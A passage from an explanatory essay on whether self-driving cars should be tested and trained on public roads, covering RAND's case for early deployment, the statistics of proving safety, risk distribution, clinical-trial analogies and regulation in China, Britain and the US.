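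Both scenarios start with cars that are already safer than people, so the 1.1 million lives are not an estimate for the test car. Kalra extends the argument to cars that are worse than human drivers, but only as a possibility. With the invented numbers above, bringing the safer car forward by little more than a day would save enough lives to offset the trial's extra death. Even a 1% chance of bringing it forward by a year would save about three lives on average.

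If a policy far from finished had 100 times the human death rate, the test cars would kill about 1,090 people in the same billion miles. The trial would have to bring the safer car forward by more than three years to prevent as many deaths as it caused. A policy that needs its safety driver to take over every 18 meters, like the one Kendall and colleagues trained, could have a much higher death rate than that if it drove alone.

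### What test driving can prove

Premise 2 of RAND's case comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). The earlier 3/p calculation also applies here, with p as a human driver's chance of a fatal crash in each mile. A car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a death. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

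The same statistics also make RAND's recommended rule hard to apply. A car that is 10% safer would have to drive about 22 billion miles before a regulator could expect to detect the difference in deaths, which would take the hundred cars about a thousand years. A regulator therefore can't check the 10% by counting deaths before release, and RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted method for measuring whether a car has reached a given safety level.

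Researchers can judge safety sooner from less serious crashes than from fatal ones. Kalra and Paddock find that a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driving software matches the human injury rate. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, especially if the software makes different mistakes from people.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to the 275 million in the calculation. Even so, Koopman wrote in 2026 that no company had enough data for a credible conclusion about deaths. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but Waymo has changed its software many times.

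### Whether the cars need the public

Premise 3 is the part of RAND's case most open to challenge. *The Enemy of Good* accepts that waiting might cause no extra deaths if cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but calls this implausible.

That judgment looks weaker now. Gigaflow's policy learned to drive entirely in simulation, and Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's total mileage is less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year, so a company can make cars far more than 10% safer than human drivers without deploying millions of them. But Waymo's cars did use public roads, and the result concerns injuries in selected cities, so it is stronger evidence against the need for wide deployment than against the need for any road trials.

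Kalra describes a way to use ordinary traffic with little added risk. In *shadow mode*, a person drives while the software decides what it would have done, and the computer compares the two. A large fleet could collect enough data for this within weeks or months. Because the software's choices are never carried out, the comparison can reveal a mistake but not what would have happened after it, as with behavior cloning.

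### Who gains and who is hurt

Counting lives saved and lost ignores whose lives they are. Koopman and Widen object that early deployment moves risk from future road users to present ones, who may never benefit. The 327 people saved in the invented example are also anonymous and in the future, while the family of the person killed in the trial will know which car killed their relative.

Airbags show that this can happen with a technology that saves lives overall. According to Kalra, they saved 8,369 people in the United States between 1987 and 2001. But early airbags had to open with enough force to protect an adult man without a seat belt, which made them dangerous to children, small women and the elderly. Regulators attributed 291 deaths to airbags between 1990 and July 2008. The official 1977 estimate of about 9,000 lives saved a year was also far too optimistic.

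Koopman gives a more extreme example, in which automated cars reduce US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He doubts that anyone would find this acceptable. He calls such patterns *risk hot spots* and thinks developers should have to avoid them as well as reduce total harm. His other conditions include following the rules of the road, driving defensively, and not shifting risk onto an identifiable group.

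A defender of RAND could reply that nobody expects such an outcome, as Koopman himself says, and that such a specific fault would be easy to fix. They could also argue, more forcefully, that every extra condition can delay deployment. Brad Ideas' *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* argues that if deployment starts a year later, widespread use also comes roughly a year later. If a car that would halve deaths is held back for a year because it sometimes blocks fire trucks, people will die who would otherwise have lived.

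Koopman accepts that self-driving cars may have to save somewhat fewer lives at first, while meeting the other conditions, to gain public acceptance. He also agrees with RAND that nobody should wait for perfect cars, and would allow them on the road once they pass every threshold. He objects to treating "safer on average" as the only threshold. His position is reasonable for faults that engineers can fix quickly, but it is harder to defend when the fix takes years.

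One reader of Koopman's essay also questions his condition that automated cars shouldn't increase the overall risk of the transport system. If cheap robotaxis let people make trips they couldn't make before, total crashes might rise even though each mile is safer. The reader argues that society should weigh the value of those trips against the added danger, as it does when it allows fast driving on highways.

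### When one crash stops the program

Kalra and Groves recognize that the program can save later lives only if it continues after its own accidents. RAND quotes Kalra as saying that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life of all. She puts the right time for release somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

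Suppose that, in the invented example, the trial also has a 10% chance of causing a crash so shocking that the backlash delays the safer car by ten years. At 327 lives a year, the expected loss is 327 lives, which cancels the whole gain from having the car a year earlier. So the developer has a strong reason to avoid shocking crashes even if it cares only about the total number of deaths.

But this argument is about public reaction, so on its own it would also be a reason to hide a crash. Cruise lost its permits partly because it was accused of withholding information about one. The pedestrian's objection to being part of a trial holds whether or not the public hears about it.

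### Clinical trials as a model

Both sides of the debate over driverless cars draw comparisons with medical trials. In *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon, whom New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) identifies as Jonathan Slotkin. Slotkin points out that researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and he thinks driverless cars have reached that point. Schneier also quotes a co-author of a book on automated driving, who says that a drug trial with as many deaths would surely have been halted.

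Several of Schneier's readers answer that deaths alone don't stop a drug trial. Researchers compare patients who receive the treatment with those who don't, and people die in both groups. The correction is fair and also applies to Slotkin, since Waymo's comparison with human drivers isn't a randomized trial. But medicine also protects people in ways that road trials often don't.

Patients must consent, but bystanders have no practical way to do so. A company can mark its test cars and publish where they drive, but a pedestrian who objects can only stay off the street. Newcomb, a journalist, reports that the philosopher Patrick Lin has suggested such tests may be research on human subjects and need approval from an ethics board. An elected council could also decide on behalf of its residents. Either way, someone other than the developer would decide, though that isn't the same as asking the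 person at risk.

Early drug trials are small, and early road trials can easily be small too. Kalra proposes stages like those for new drugs, with a lower safety threshold for small pilots in controlled settings and a higher one for general use. A slow car on a few streets puts fewer people at risk and hits less hard if it crashes.

Stopping rules carry over too, provided they don't depend on deaths. At the human rate, one death occurs about every 92 million miles, so a trial could be very dangerous for a long time before the number of deaths made that clear. Injury crashes are more useful because they happen more often. Suppose a developer agrees to stop if its cars have eight injury crashes within a million miles. Waymo's figure for human drivers is 3.77 per million miles. A car as safe as those drivers would have about a 4% chance of being stopped by bad luck. The chance of being stopped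 would be about 48% for a car twice as dangerous and 88% for one three times as dangerous.

A rule can also require the trial to stop after specified behavior, such as passing a stopped school bus, before anyone gets hurt. When Austin's school district asked Waymo to pause, the company could decide whether to do so. Under a rule set beforehand, it would not have had that choice.

*Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) takes two more protections from medicine, and neither requires anything from the bystanders it protects. Test subjects should keep the existing standard of care, so a developer shouldn't switch off a safety feature the car already has, as Uber did with Volvo's emergency braking. Developers should also have to report harmful events. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) would extend reporting to near-crashes and disengagements of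 the automated system.

In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue that when a human supervisor is the main safeguard, the developer should make a documented case that this person will be alert and able to respond. After the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, developers can't simply assume that the supervisor will be.

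Premise 4 is too strong as an absolute rule, because it would forbid ordinary driving, which also imposes a risk of death on people who never agreed to it. But the promise of saving lives later justifies a road trial only if the trial is needed to save them. If developers can learn the same thing in a simulator or on a closed track, that promise doesn't justify putting pedestrians at risk. Even when they can't, they need good evidence that the added risk is small, and someone independent who can stop the trial.

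### What the law requires

China comes closest to regulating learning on customers. In February 2025, the government issued a notice on approvals, recalls and remote software updates for cars with driver assistance, as CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* explains. On March 29, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed at high speed and killed three people, shortly after its driver had been using assisted driving. At a meeting in April, according to GDN Online, the industry ministry told carmakers that the notice meant they could no longer test and improve driver assistance through remote updates to customers' cars without approval. They must also test enough beforehand to show that an update is reliable.

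InsideEVs describes the rule as a ban on using the public as beta testers. The rule covers improvement as well as testing, so it limits the slow trial loop at the step where new software reaches customers. Because it governs updates, it doesn't by itself prevent a company from collecting ordinary driving data to train a policy elsewhere. In September 2025, China also drafted a standard that would require cars with assisted driving to monitor their drivers, according to Caixin Global's *China drafts rule to disable assisted driving systems for inattentive drivers* (2025).

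Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorized cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver, and to make the roads safer overall. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026. Those permits can cover both finished automated vehicles and vehicles on trial to develop them. Services that resemble taxis need the consent of the local licensing authority, which gives residents an indirect say. Developers can already test with a safety driver under ordinary road law. The Act covers development trials but has no separate category for a policy that learns while it drives.

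In California, a company needs one permit to test self-driving cars with a trained driver inside, another to test them without a driver, and a third to deploy them to the public. Carrying paying passengers also requires permission from the state's utilities commission. The permits depend on who is in the car and who may use it, so a driving policy that changes after every run and a fixed one that engineers are only checking would normally both count as being in testing. The state can suspend a permit when it finds an unreasonable risk, as it did with Cruise, but no set number of crashes triggers a suspension.

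US federal law intervenes later. Koopman and Widen write that manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, with no government approval before release. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it finds a defect, and its inquiries into Waymo's school bus violations followed this process. Companies must also report certain crashes. None of these rules distinguishes training from other driving. But federal law is more lenient towards testing than sale. Since 2015, it has allowed established manufacturers to use public roads to test or evaluate vehicles that don't meet the federal standards, provided they use the vehicles for nothing else and don't sell them afterwards.
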